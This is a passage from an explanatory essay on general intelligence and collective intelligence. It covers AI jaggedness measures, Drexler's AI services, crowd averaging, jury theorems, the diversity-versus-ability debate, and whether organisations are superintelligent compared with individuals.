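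So a learner needs some assumption about the world, but not a separate one for each subject. The assumption that causes tend to persist, or that similar things behave in similar ways, is useful in medicine, cooking and engineering. Legg and Hutter make an assumption of this sort by giving more weight to worlds with simple rules, and this weighting is why some agents can score higher than others on their measure.

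In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make the practical case for specialisation. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of current language models, is a co-author. They argue that as a system with finite energy takes on more tasks, the energy available for each falls to almost nothing. That would follow if tasks had nothing in common, but somebody who learns to read can use the skill in both law and chemistry. They accept that related tasks can help each other, but say that unrelated tasks may compete for a model's capacity and make it worse at both. They doubt that one AI could predict how proteins fold and also do laundry as well as two specialists.

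Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that humans are general. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and seeing, and people mistake this for generality because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Goldfeder and colleagues question whether Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is any good at chess, since an ordinary computer program plays far better.

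Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered LeCun in December 2025, writing that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis argued that a brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* quotes his description of brains as "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

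Humans are not universal, but no finite system is, so this can't explain the difference between Carlsen and a chess engine. Carlsen can learn to drive, cook or run a business, which the engine can't do. One system can therefore be more general than another without being universal, and this comparative sense of generality is the one that matters when someone asks whether an AI could take over the work of a group.

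The dispute also matters less for the future of AI than it seems. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a machine that could learn to surpass people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They reject the label "general" for such a machine, but it would be more capable than what most people imagine as AGI.

In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun suggested that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training. Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, took a position between them. He thought reasoning was becoming more general, but models could not yet learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.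 GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on games it had not seen before is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view. Vinyals's point about learning from experience is harder to dismiss, because a model can solve a new game and retain nothing afterwards unless it has kept notes.

### Uneven ability profiles

Researchers call a system "jagged" when it does some hard things superbly and fails at others that most people find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. For each task they take the model's score $x$, subtract the human average $\mu$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma$:

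$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these $z$ values across tasks. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives $z = 1.99$. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which gives $z = -1.02$. Its index is therefore 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had $z$ values of 2.29 and 0.47, so it was better at both tasks and more even, with an index of 0.91.

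Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and the DeepMind researchers offer the numbers only as an illustration. The index doesn't measure how good a system is, since one that was equally bad at everything would score a perfect 0. It also caps each $z$ at a value such as 3 so that extreme results don't dominate, which means a calculator's huge lead at multiplication would count for no more than a very gifted person's.

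People are uneven in their abilities too, and even the average of a large population is stronger in some areas than others. A model counts as jagged only when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. The difference is awkward in practice because people know roughly what to expect of each other. Someone who can explain a difficult proof can normally count the words in a sentence, but it isn't safe to assume this of a language model.

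*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes part of the problem to weak metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own performance. A person who is weaker than a machine at every step of a job may still finish it more reliably, because they notice errors and correct them before they build up. If this is right, improving a model's self-monitoring would do more to make it general than raising its best scores further.

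Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, arguing that any way of combining so many different abilities into a single number is arbitrary. Two equally reasonable formulas might weight the tasks differently, so that one ranks a system well above a human and the other ranks it well below. Neither a silly mistake nor an excellent IQ test result therefore proves whether a system has general intelligence.

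Their argument is a serious problem for claims that an AI has reached "human level", because an uneven model will be ahead under some weightings and behind under others. It is much less of a problem for superintelligence, because a system that beats its rivals at every task is ahead under any weighting, and most definitions of ASI require nearly that. The hard cases come earlier, when an AI is better than a team at some parts of a job and worse at others.

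### Whether narrow systems add up to a general one

If some specialist system can supply each ability, perhaps enough of them would make a general intelligence. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the most thorough version of this idea, which he called "comprehensive AI services", in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

Drexler observes that people mostly want particular tasks done, such as translating a document or designing a part. A service can do such a task with limited time and resources, deliver the result and stop. AlphaFold fits this description, and Goldfeder and colleagues likewise expect specialized systems to do best wherever accuracy matters most. But some valuable work isn't divided into clear tasks in advance. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's achievements the translation of Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming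 language to another in under two weeks. A job like that involves many small tasks, and part of the work is finding out what they are.

His next premise is that developing AI also consists of tasks, so AI services can help to build new AI services. This is probably the most important step, because a fixed collection of narrow systems fails at any task that none of them covers, while a collection that can produce new members may be able to cover it. Recent evidence supports him, since GPT-6 Astra built its own tools for unfamiliar games. Genewein and colleagues also expect advanced AIs to train specialist copies of themselves as needed and halt them afterwards. In both cases, though, a general model builds the specialist.

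Drexler also treats planning and coordination as services. One system can propose several plans, others can criticise them, and people can choose among them. He concludes that people could get superintelligent results in every field without building a unified agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

The main reply is that something still has to choose the services and connect them. Imagine a city that wants its ambulances to arrive sooner. It has excellent systems for forecasting traffic, planning routes and scheduling crews, and it uses each one to improve its part of the service. But suppose the main delay is at the hospital, where ambulances queue because the emergency department is full. A route planner would not detect this. Somebody has to look at the whole problem and realise that the city has been trying to improve the wrong things.

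In the three-environment example, three specialists, each perfect in one environment, would together score 0.875 if a dispatcher always chose the right one. If the dispatcher chose correctly only 60% of the time and a wrong choice earned nothing, they would score 0.525, the same as the mediocre generalist. They would earn nothing in a fourth environment without a specialist. Legg and Hutter's agents also have to work out which environment they are in from what they observe, so dispatching can be the hardest part of the task.

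A defender of the services model can answer that the dispatcher need not be one general system. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain as a "system of systems", and some language models already send each piece of text to specialised parts of their own network. The generality may then lie in how the parts work together. This is a good answer, but it means that the collection as a whole is a general reasoner. Drexler could accept that, since the subtitle of his report presents AI services "as General Intelligence". He denies that general capability requires an agent with its own long-term goals, and the reply about dispatching does not refute this. But the dispatcher might itself become an agent, because to run a project for months it has to remember its aims, revise its plans and decide what to do next.

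People can also connect narrow systems. In the grid of performance and breadth, the example of a general system with no AI is Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where software gives people small jobs. It can do almost anything because the workers can. A city whose staff choose between narrow AI services would be general for the same reason, and its staff would limit how fast and how well it worked.

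Developers currently compromise by putting a general model at the centre and giving it narrow tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that keeps a robot balanced. The tools fill many of the gaps in the model's abilities, but only when the model detects that it needs them. Models can learn to send problems to the right tool, though, as Mohsenvand's training for exact arithmetic showed.

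Tools also change the comparison with people. Morris, Altman and colleagues define their index for a model and a human population that both work unaided, but add that calculators and search engines could substantially change either side's results. A language model that loses to a team of accountants when neither has a spreadsheet might win if given one, but a fair comparison would give the accountants spreadsheets too.

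## When a group judges better than its members

A team of accountants' performance depends on its tools and on how it combines its members' opinions into one answer. A collective judgement is an estimate, forecast or decision that combines several people's views. Depending on the conditions, it can be far more or far less accurate than a typical member's own view.

### Averaging guesses

Suppose three people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 100. They say 80, 110 and 140, so their average is 110 and the crowd is off by 10. The individual errors are 20, 10 and 40, and their squares (400, 100 and 1,600) average 700. The guesses also differ from their own average by 30, 0 and 30, and the squares of these differences average 600. Subtracting this spread from the average squared error gives 700 − 600 = 100, the square of the crowd's error.

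This is not a coincidence. For any guesses $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, and any true value $\theta$,

$$(\bar{x} - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

To prove it, we write each person's error as the difference between their estimate and the average plus the difference between the average and the truth. We then square this sum and average over everyone. The cross terms cancel because differences from an average always add up to zero.

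Since the spread cannot be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the identity guarantees only this, and the crowd may still do worse than most of its members. If four people correctly guess 100 and a fifth guesses 150, the average is 110, which is further off than four of the five guesses. In the first example, the person who guessed 110 did as well as the crowd.

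The identity also doesn't mean a group should seek more disagreement. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) criticises arguments that treat it this way, because a change that widens the spread usually alters the individual errors too. If the third person guesses 170 instead of 140, the spread rises from 600 to 1,400, but the average individual error rises from 700 to 1,800, and the crowd's squared error rises from 100 to 400. Disagreement helps when people err in opposite directions, but here another guess that is far too high adds to the error.

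### Majority votes

For yes-or-no questions, the classic result is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote, each is right with probability $p$, and their votes are independent. The chance that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows.

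The theorem works in reverse when each voter is right less than half the time. If each of 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and the group would do better to let one randomly chosen member decide. This can happen when a question misleads most people in the same way, as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" might.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the implausible conclusion that a huge group is practically infallible to unjustified premises. They think the weaker conclusion, that larger groups are more reliable, is sound. They also argue that the theorem's two premises, competence and independence, are in tension, partly because people usually become competent by studying the evidence, and they often study the same evidence.

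Suppose that in each case, 101 jurors all rely on the same police report, and that the report is misleading in one case out of ten. Each juror is right 64% of the time when the report is sound and 24% of the time when it is misleading, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority now gets nearly all the sound cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 90% of the time. Adding ten thousand more jurors would not raise that figure, because they would all read the same report.

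### Correlated errors

The same problem limits averages. Errors are correlated when people tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. If everybody's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two people's errors have correlation $r$, the variance of the group's average error is $\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)r)/n$. For independent people it would be $\sigma^2/n$. A group of $n$ correlated people is therefore as good as a smaller group of independent ones, whose size is

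$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

At a correlation of $r = 0.3$, ten people count as 2.7 independent judges and 1,000 people count as about 3.3. The number never exceeds $1/r$, however many people join. Reducing the correlation helps much more than adding people. At $r = 0.1$, the same 1,000 people would count as nearly ten independent judges.

This matters for any group whose members had the same teachers or read the same newspapers, and even more for copies of one AI. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that language models from the same family are substantially more correlated than models from different families.

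### Markets, track records and discussion

A simple average gives everyone the same weight, which wastes information if some people are known to be better. Suppose one forecaster's errors typically have a size of 10 and another's a size of 20, and the errors are independent. Averaging the two forecasts equally gives a typical error of about 11.2, which is worse than using the better forecast alone. Giving the better forecaster four times the weight reduces the error to about 8.9, so even the weaker forecast helps. But reliable weights need a long record of past answers, of the kind that forecasting tournaments produce, because after a handful of questions the best record may be due to luck.

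A prediction market weights people's judgments without anyone calculating the weights. People trade a contract that pays, for example, $1 if an event happens. If the contract costs 60 cents and a trader has good evidence that the event is 80% likely, buying it earns 20 cents on average, and the purchase pushes the price up. The market pays people to disagree with the current estimate when they know something, and lets those who know nothing stay out. But the traders who stake the most money have the most influence, and confident, wealthy traders can be wrong. Traders who treat the price as their evidence also add no information to it.

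Neither method lets people combine their reasons, which requires discussion. If one member of a team finds a mistake in a proof, she can show it to the others, and the team becomes as good as its best member on that point. This works best when a correct answer is easy to recognise once explained. Where it isn't, *The more the merrier?* found that larger groups might not be preferable on complex problems. It lists known harms of group dynamics, including polarisation, free-riding and groupthink, and notes that coordination takes more effort as the team grows.

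Discussion can also make people more accurate without making the group more accurate. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the averaging identity before and after people influence each other, and shows that the change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in spread. If the three people with the jar talk and all settle on 110, their average squared error falls from 700 to 100, but the group's stays at 100. If they instead give in to the most confident member and settle on 140, both errors become 1,600.

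Herding, in which people copy those who spoke earlier, can undo most of Condorcet's effect even when everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose the 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time announce their answers one after another, and each weighs the earlier answers against their own evidence. If the first two agree, the third should go along with them even if her own evidence points the other way, since it is two against one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the group never learns what evidence the rest of them have. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel and the process starts again with the next pair. Both members of a pair are right 36% of the time and wrong 16% of the time, so the whole group ends up wrong in 16/(36 + 16), or about 31%, of cases. With a secret ballot, it would be wrong in about 2%.

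Information that only one member holds causes a different problem. Imagine five people choosing between two job applicants. All five know the same two good things about the first, and each knows a different good thing about the second. Each person sees two points against one, so all five vote for the first applicant, even though their combined information favors the second, five points to two. Talking would fix this if people shared what only they knew, but they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

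### When a group contradicts itself

When a group answers several connected questions by majority vote, its answers may contradict each other even if every member is consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract (p) and whether the defendant broke it (q). The defendant owes damages only if both are true.

| | p: valid contract | q: defendant broke it | p and q: damages |
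|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The court has found that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but also that these are not both true. With more premises, the gap between support for each one and support for all of them can be wider. If three separate fifths of an electorate each reject a different one of three premises, every premise passes with 80% support, but only 40% of voters accept all three.

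One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid this. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that none can, if the group has to judge at least two separate propositions and their conjunction, and the rule must also meet four conditions:

- it works for every combination of views that consistent people might hold;
- it counts all members equally;
- its verdict on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition;
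- its verdicts are consistent and leave no question open.

The proof is short for three judges. Under the second and third conditions, the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many votes it gets. When a proposition gets two votes, its negation gets one, and the group has to accept exactly one of them. So the group must either accept whatever gets two votes and reject whatever gets one, or do the opposite. In the contract case, majority voting accepts p and q separately but rejects "p and q". The opposite rule rejects p and q separately but accepts "p and q", which is also contradictory.

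A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. It can let a chairperson decide, so members no longer count equally. It can require unanimity, which leaves many questions open. Or it can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, but then the court awards damages even though two of its three judges think it shouldn't.

Voting on each premise and deducing the conclusion can be much more accurate than voting on the conclusion directly. Suppose both premises are true and each of 101 judges is right about each one 60% of the time, independently. Each judge accepts both premises only 36% of the time, so a direct majority vote on damages gives the wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Separate majority votes on the premises get both right about 96% of the time.

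But someone must first decide which propositions are premises, and people often disagree about that. Real groups also rarely vote on everything at once. A board may accept p in March and q in June, then reject "p and q" in October without noticing the conflict. To reason consistently, the board needs someone to keep track of its earlier conclusions and a way to decide which to give up when they conflict. Voting on each question as it arises doesn't provide either.

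### A general factor of group performance

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number for general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Each group then played draughts against a computer.

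Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18%. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30–50%. A group's *c* score also predicted how well it played draughts ($r = 0.52$), while the average intelligence of its members hardly did ($r = 0.18$, not statistically significant). In a second study of 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44% of the variation, and *c* again predicted performance on a final architectural design task.

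In the two studies combined, *c* correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and the intelligence of its cleverest member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eye test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

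The least secure finding is that members' intelligence matters so little. With 40 groups, a correlation must be above roughly 0.3 to be statistically significant, so the first study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Critics have also questioned what *c* measures. According to *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012), Woodley and Bell suggested in 2011 that it might largely reflect members' personalities.

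The evidence for the factor itself is stronger. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) cites experiments from 2015 and 2021 that also found such a factor, although Woolley worked on both. It seems fairly likely that some groups do better than others across many tasks, but much less certain that their members' intelligence has little to do with it.

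A high *c* score only means that a group does better than other groups, not that it beats its best member. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) apply that stricter standard to MoltBook, a social network for more than two million AI agents. They posted problems on the network and found that the agents' joint answers were far less accurate than those of one leading model working alone. Most posts got no reply, so the agents had little chance to build on each other's work.

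In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose an even stricter comparison, between a group and one member who has the group's entire budget. For people, this would mean comparing five analysts who work for one day with one analyst who works for five days. Otherwise, the group could win only because it had more hours, not because its members worked together.

### Whether diversity beats ability

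In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) made the more surprising claim that a randomly chosen group can do better than a group of the best individual problem solvers. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value up to 100, and the aim is to find a high one. Each searcher has three step lengths between 1 and 12. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none of the three helps. The next searcher then continues from that point. The ten best searchers out of 1,320 reached an average of 92.56 as a group, while ten chosen at random reached 94.53. The best searchers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

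They also proved a theorem, and a small example from Romaniega shows how it works. A problem has four solutions, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Ann can improve a solution from 1/4 to 1/2 and from 3/4 to 1. Ben can only improve one from 1/2 to 3/4. Averaged over all four starting points, Ann reaches 0.75 and Ben 0.69, so Ann is the better solver. But two copies of Ann starting from 1/4 get stuck at 1/2, while Ann and Ben together reach 1, because Ben can take the step from 1/2 to 3/4 that Ann can't.

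The theorem assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best one, that for every solution except the best, some solver can improve it, and that one solver is better than all the others. If the groups are large enough and come from a large enough pool, a randomly chosen group will then beat a group of the best individuals.

The mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, attacked both results. She gave a counterexample to the theorem as published, which fails if two solutions can have the same value. She considers the corrected theorem trivial. If there are six different solvers, fifty random picks will probably include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 picks will be fifty copies of the single best solver, which no real group would be. She also argued that the random groups in the simulation won because they were random, not because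 they were diverse. Groups she built to score as high as possible on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity did worse than the typical random group.

Defenders of the theorem have replied to the last point. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reran the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They note that the original measure of diversity does not closely track how many different step lengths a group has. As Thompson herself describes it, the measure compares step lengths position by position, so it rates the steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same numbers. When Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, those groups did beat random ones. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, another reply, calls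 Thompson's objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her point about randomness is valuable.

Grim and colleagues also found a bigger weakness in the simulation. The values on the circle are completely random, so a searcher who does best on one circle has no advantage on the next, and the "best" searchers were merely lucky. When the researchers made neighbouring points similar, as in problems where an answer can be improved gradually, skill carried over between circles. Groups of the best searchers then did slightly better than random groups, although random groups did better again when searchers could choose from a wider range of steps.

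Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but doubt that the model is much help in choosing between diversity and ability. In nearly half of their runs, the random group's members had all twelve step lengths between them, so the group could try them all. On circles with a pattern that skilled searchers could exploit, high-ability groups did better when groups were small and the pattern was simple, and diverse groups did slightly better when groups were larger and the pattern was more complex.

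The theorem therefore shows that the best individuals may not make the best team if they all get stuck on the same problems, but not that a varied group of amateurs beats a group of experts. The group's advantage depends on a limit that the model places on each member. A single searcher with all twelve step lengths would get stuck only where none of the twelve helps, just like a group that covers them all. Thompson points out that an even simpler program, which checks all 2,000 points, would always find the highest one on its own.

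## What companies and other organisations can and cannot do better than one person

The groups in these simulations and experiments were small, and most worked together only briefly. A company can employ a hundred thousand people for decades, train them for particular jobs and replace those who leave. Some writers conclude that such organisations are already superintelligent. If they are right, people have lived alongside superintelligence for a long time, and AI may be less of a break with the past than it seems.

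### Weyl's claim that superintelligence already exists

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a talk at Harvard in November 2025 that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are superintelligences because they have capabilities that humans lack on their own, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It’s Social* (2025) adds markets to his list. In his view, superintelligence is thousands of years old, and AI is another way of extending the relationships between people.

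Weyl thinks intelligence depends less on doing tasks the way a human would than on a system's ability to monitor itself and respond to new information, so his point is about more than how much a large group gets done. His example is Kaizen, the Japanese system of factory management, in which managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process so that they could improve their own steps. The factory could keep getting better at building cars without any line worker having to understand everything that goes into one.

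He also stresses common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but only when a child laughs does each person learn that the others see it too. The crowd can then act on what its members already knew privately. Nobody in the crowd could have achieved this just by thinking harder, so the ability belongs to the group.

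The weak point is Weyl's standard, which requires only a capability that no member has alone. Three friends at a quiz meet it, because together they can answer more questions than any one of them. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, grants that SpaceX designs better rockets than any single engineer could, but replies that a calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic. To be superintelligent even in the distributive sense, an organisation would have to beat each individual at virtually everything. No organisation can be superintelligent in the collective sense, which requires beating humanity as a whole, because humanity includes that organisation and could always give it the task.

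The distributive claim is the one worth testing, and whether it holds depends on the task. Miles excludes any AI that a company uses, because otherwise part of the company's advantage would come from AI, which is what the company is being compared with.

### What dividing the work adds

Specialisation lets a group know more than any member has time to learn. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* cites the essay *I, Pencil*, which describes the many separate processes involved in making a pencil, each requiring skills that take a long time to acquire. A hospital likewise treats many more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors could.

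Miles argues that specialisation makes a group's intelligence broader but not higher, because each part of the work is still only as good as the best specialist's. That is true of each part, but the whole product can be much better than any one specialist could make alone. Suppose an aircraft has four systems and is only as good as the weakest, and each of four engineers would score 90 out of 100 on the system in her own field and 40 on the others. Any one of them working alone would design a 40-point aircraft, but together they would design a 90-point one. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia largely about AI safety, makes the same point about Boeing, whose best airliner is probably far better than anything one of its engineers could design.

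Organisations can do far more intellectual work than any individual because their members work in parallel. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. States also work this way when they count a whole population or hold trials in every large town on the same morning. Of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, companies and states therefore most resemble the collective kind, although he reserves that label for something much more powerful.

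### Serial steps and slow reactions

Extra staff help much less with serial work, where one step has to wait for another. Suppose a job would take one person 100 days. Any number of people can share 80 days of the work, but the other 20 days are serial. Ten people finish in 20 + 8 = 28 days, and a hundred people in 20.8 days. However many the company hires, the job takes at least 20 days, so staffing can never make it more than five times faster. In general, if a fraction $s$ of the work is serial, $n$ workers speed it up by a factor of

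$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

which approaches $1/s$ as $n$ grows. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. One person who could think and work ten times faster than normal would finish the same job in 10 days, sooner than any number of ordinary employees.

The formula can overstate what companies gain from adding people, because it assumes that workers lose no time coordinating. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. The formula can also understate the gain, because companies mostly hire people to take on bigger jobs, not to finish the same job sooner, and they gain far more in scale than in speed. If the serial part still took 20 days, a hundred people could spend the next 80 days doing 8,000 days of parallel work. They would complete about 80 times as much as one person in the same 100 days.

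Miles draws a related distinction between throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, and latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. A large insurer may settle thousands of claims a day and still need months to decide whether to insure a new kind of risk, because actuaries, lawyers and a board must each review the proposal in turn. The company cannot decide faster than the slowest person whose agreement it needs. According to AISafety.info, no number of people could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move.

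An organisation can react faster by letting one person decide, as an airline does when it leaves an emergency landing to the pilot. But in the few seconds the pilot has to decide, the airline has only the pilot's intelligence, however many experts it employs. Miles thinks the slowness of corporations is a big part of what makes them controllable, since even governments sometimes react in time to deal with them.

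### The best of many ideas

Some tasks can't be divided into parts. A good strategy or a new theory often has to come from one person, but a company can ask many people for suggestions and keep the best. To estimate how much this helps, Miles treats the quality of each person's idea as a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120.

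If the chance that one idea scores below $x$ is $F(x)$, the chance that all $n$ ideas do is $F(x)^n$, and from this one can work out the average quality of the best:

$$\text{expected best of } n = 100 + 20\,e_n$$

Here $e_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Number of ideas | Expected quality of the best | Figure Miles gives |
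|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 107 |
| 10 | 131 | none |
| 100 | 150 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | about 135 |
| 8 billion | 228 | none |

Miles ran a simulation instead of calculating the answer, and the figures he gives in the video are too low for the model he describes. They would fit a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12. His conclusion still holds with the correct figures. The first hundred people add 50 points, but the next nine hundred add only 15, and asking everyone on Earth would add another 63.

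The large team is still very good by individual standards. One person has an idea worth 150 or more about once in 160 attempts, whereas the best of a thousand ideas is worth that much about 499 times in 500. Miles accepts that such a team is superintelligent in a sense, but it never has an idea that none of its members could have had.

The model also illustrates AISafety.info's claim that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity, as Albert Einstein did. Suppose the theory was an idea worth 200. The chance that at least one of ten thousand average people reaches 200 is about 0.3%. Someone whose ideas average 180, with the same spread, reaches it 16% of the time. If talent works like this, one exceptional person can be worth more than any affordable number of ordinary ones. The numbers are invented, though, and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann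 helped Einstein with the geometry.

Three assumptions in the model matter a great deal:

- **Independent ideas.** Ideas can be correlated, just as errors can. If half of the variance in quality comes from influences that everyone shares, the expected best of a thousand ideas falls from 165 to 146, which 50 or 60 independent people could match.
- **A perfect judge.** The company has to know which idea is best. If the manager misjudges each independent idea by an error that also has a standard deviation of 20, the one that looks best out of a thousand is again worth about 146 on average. With shared influences as well, it is worth about 126, no better than a perfect judge would get from six or seven independent people.
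- **No teamwork.** Each person submits a finished idea and nobody improves anyone else's.

Miles mentions the first two and concludes that the model overestimates companies. The third leads the model to underestimate them, because people in a design office or a laboratory spend much of their time fixing each other's half-good ideas. So the model is fairly accurate for a suggestion box, but it probably underestimates a good research team.

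### Recognising a good idea

In 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players. On the 37th move of their second game, it placed a stone where experts would not have thought to play. One commentator took the move for a mistake, and another said that people never play there because it is bad. Miles thinks the move more or less won the game.

Miles argues that if a company had been playing instead, its senior players would almost certainly have rejected the move, even if a junior employee had suggested it. On this argument, the intelligence of the decision-makers limits the company's strategies, however many clever people work below them. Hierarchy makes this worse. If an unusual proposal must pass four managers who would each approve it 70% of the time, it reaches the top in only 24% of cases.

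How serious this problem is depends on how easily the company can test an idea. Mathematicians can check even a very strange proof step by step, but a rocket design is harder to judge. A launch will show whether it works but is expensive, and finding a fault in the drawings takes much the same skills as designing the rocket. Business strategies are harder still to judge, because the test may take years and a company can usually try only one at a time. AlphaGo could evaluate its own unusual move because it had learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position, and it checked likely continuations before choosing. People later came to appreciate the move, but they would not have chosen it at the time.

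Groups are useful partly because they recognise many errors. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment by Shaw in which groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that the groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the person who made the suggestion usually caught the error. AI Impacts lists six other studies, and groups also did better in most of them. In one from 1952, however, groups of four did no better than pairs at games like twenty questions.

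These results are weaker evidence about how groups compare with the *best* individual. If one person solves a puzzle 20% of the time, at least one of four people working separately will solve it 59% of the time, so a group can beat the average person without any useful discussion. A test of whether people can combine their abilities to outperform an outstanding individual has to compare the group with such an individual.

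### Chess champions against the world

Several chess players have provided such a test by playing against thousands of people who vote on each move.

| Year | Single player | Number of opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | more than 50,000 | Kasparov won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | nearly 70,000 | Anand won |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | more than 143,000 | Draw |
| 2025 | Levy Rozman | 225,000 | Rozman won |

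Microsoft organised the 1999 match. As Marko and Haworth (1999) describe in *The Kasparov-World Match*, one side moved each day, and four young coaches each independently recommended a move to the World Team. Anyone could vote, and the World Team played the move with the most votes, even without a majority. Team members also argued on a public forum and used chess programs. The game lasted four months and 62 moves, and Kasparov later said he had spent more time analysing it than any other.

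One of the coaches, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, became central to the team's work. She collected suggestions from the forum, along with the replies that refuted them, in one large tree of possible moves. Stronger players began sending her their analysis. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including the 10th, which nobody had played before in a recorded game. By then the World Team worked more like a small research group with a good coordinator than like a crowd, though its decisions still had to win a public vote.

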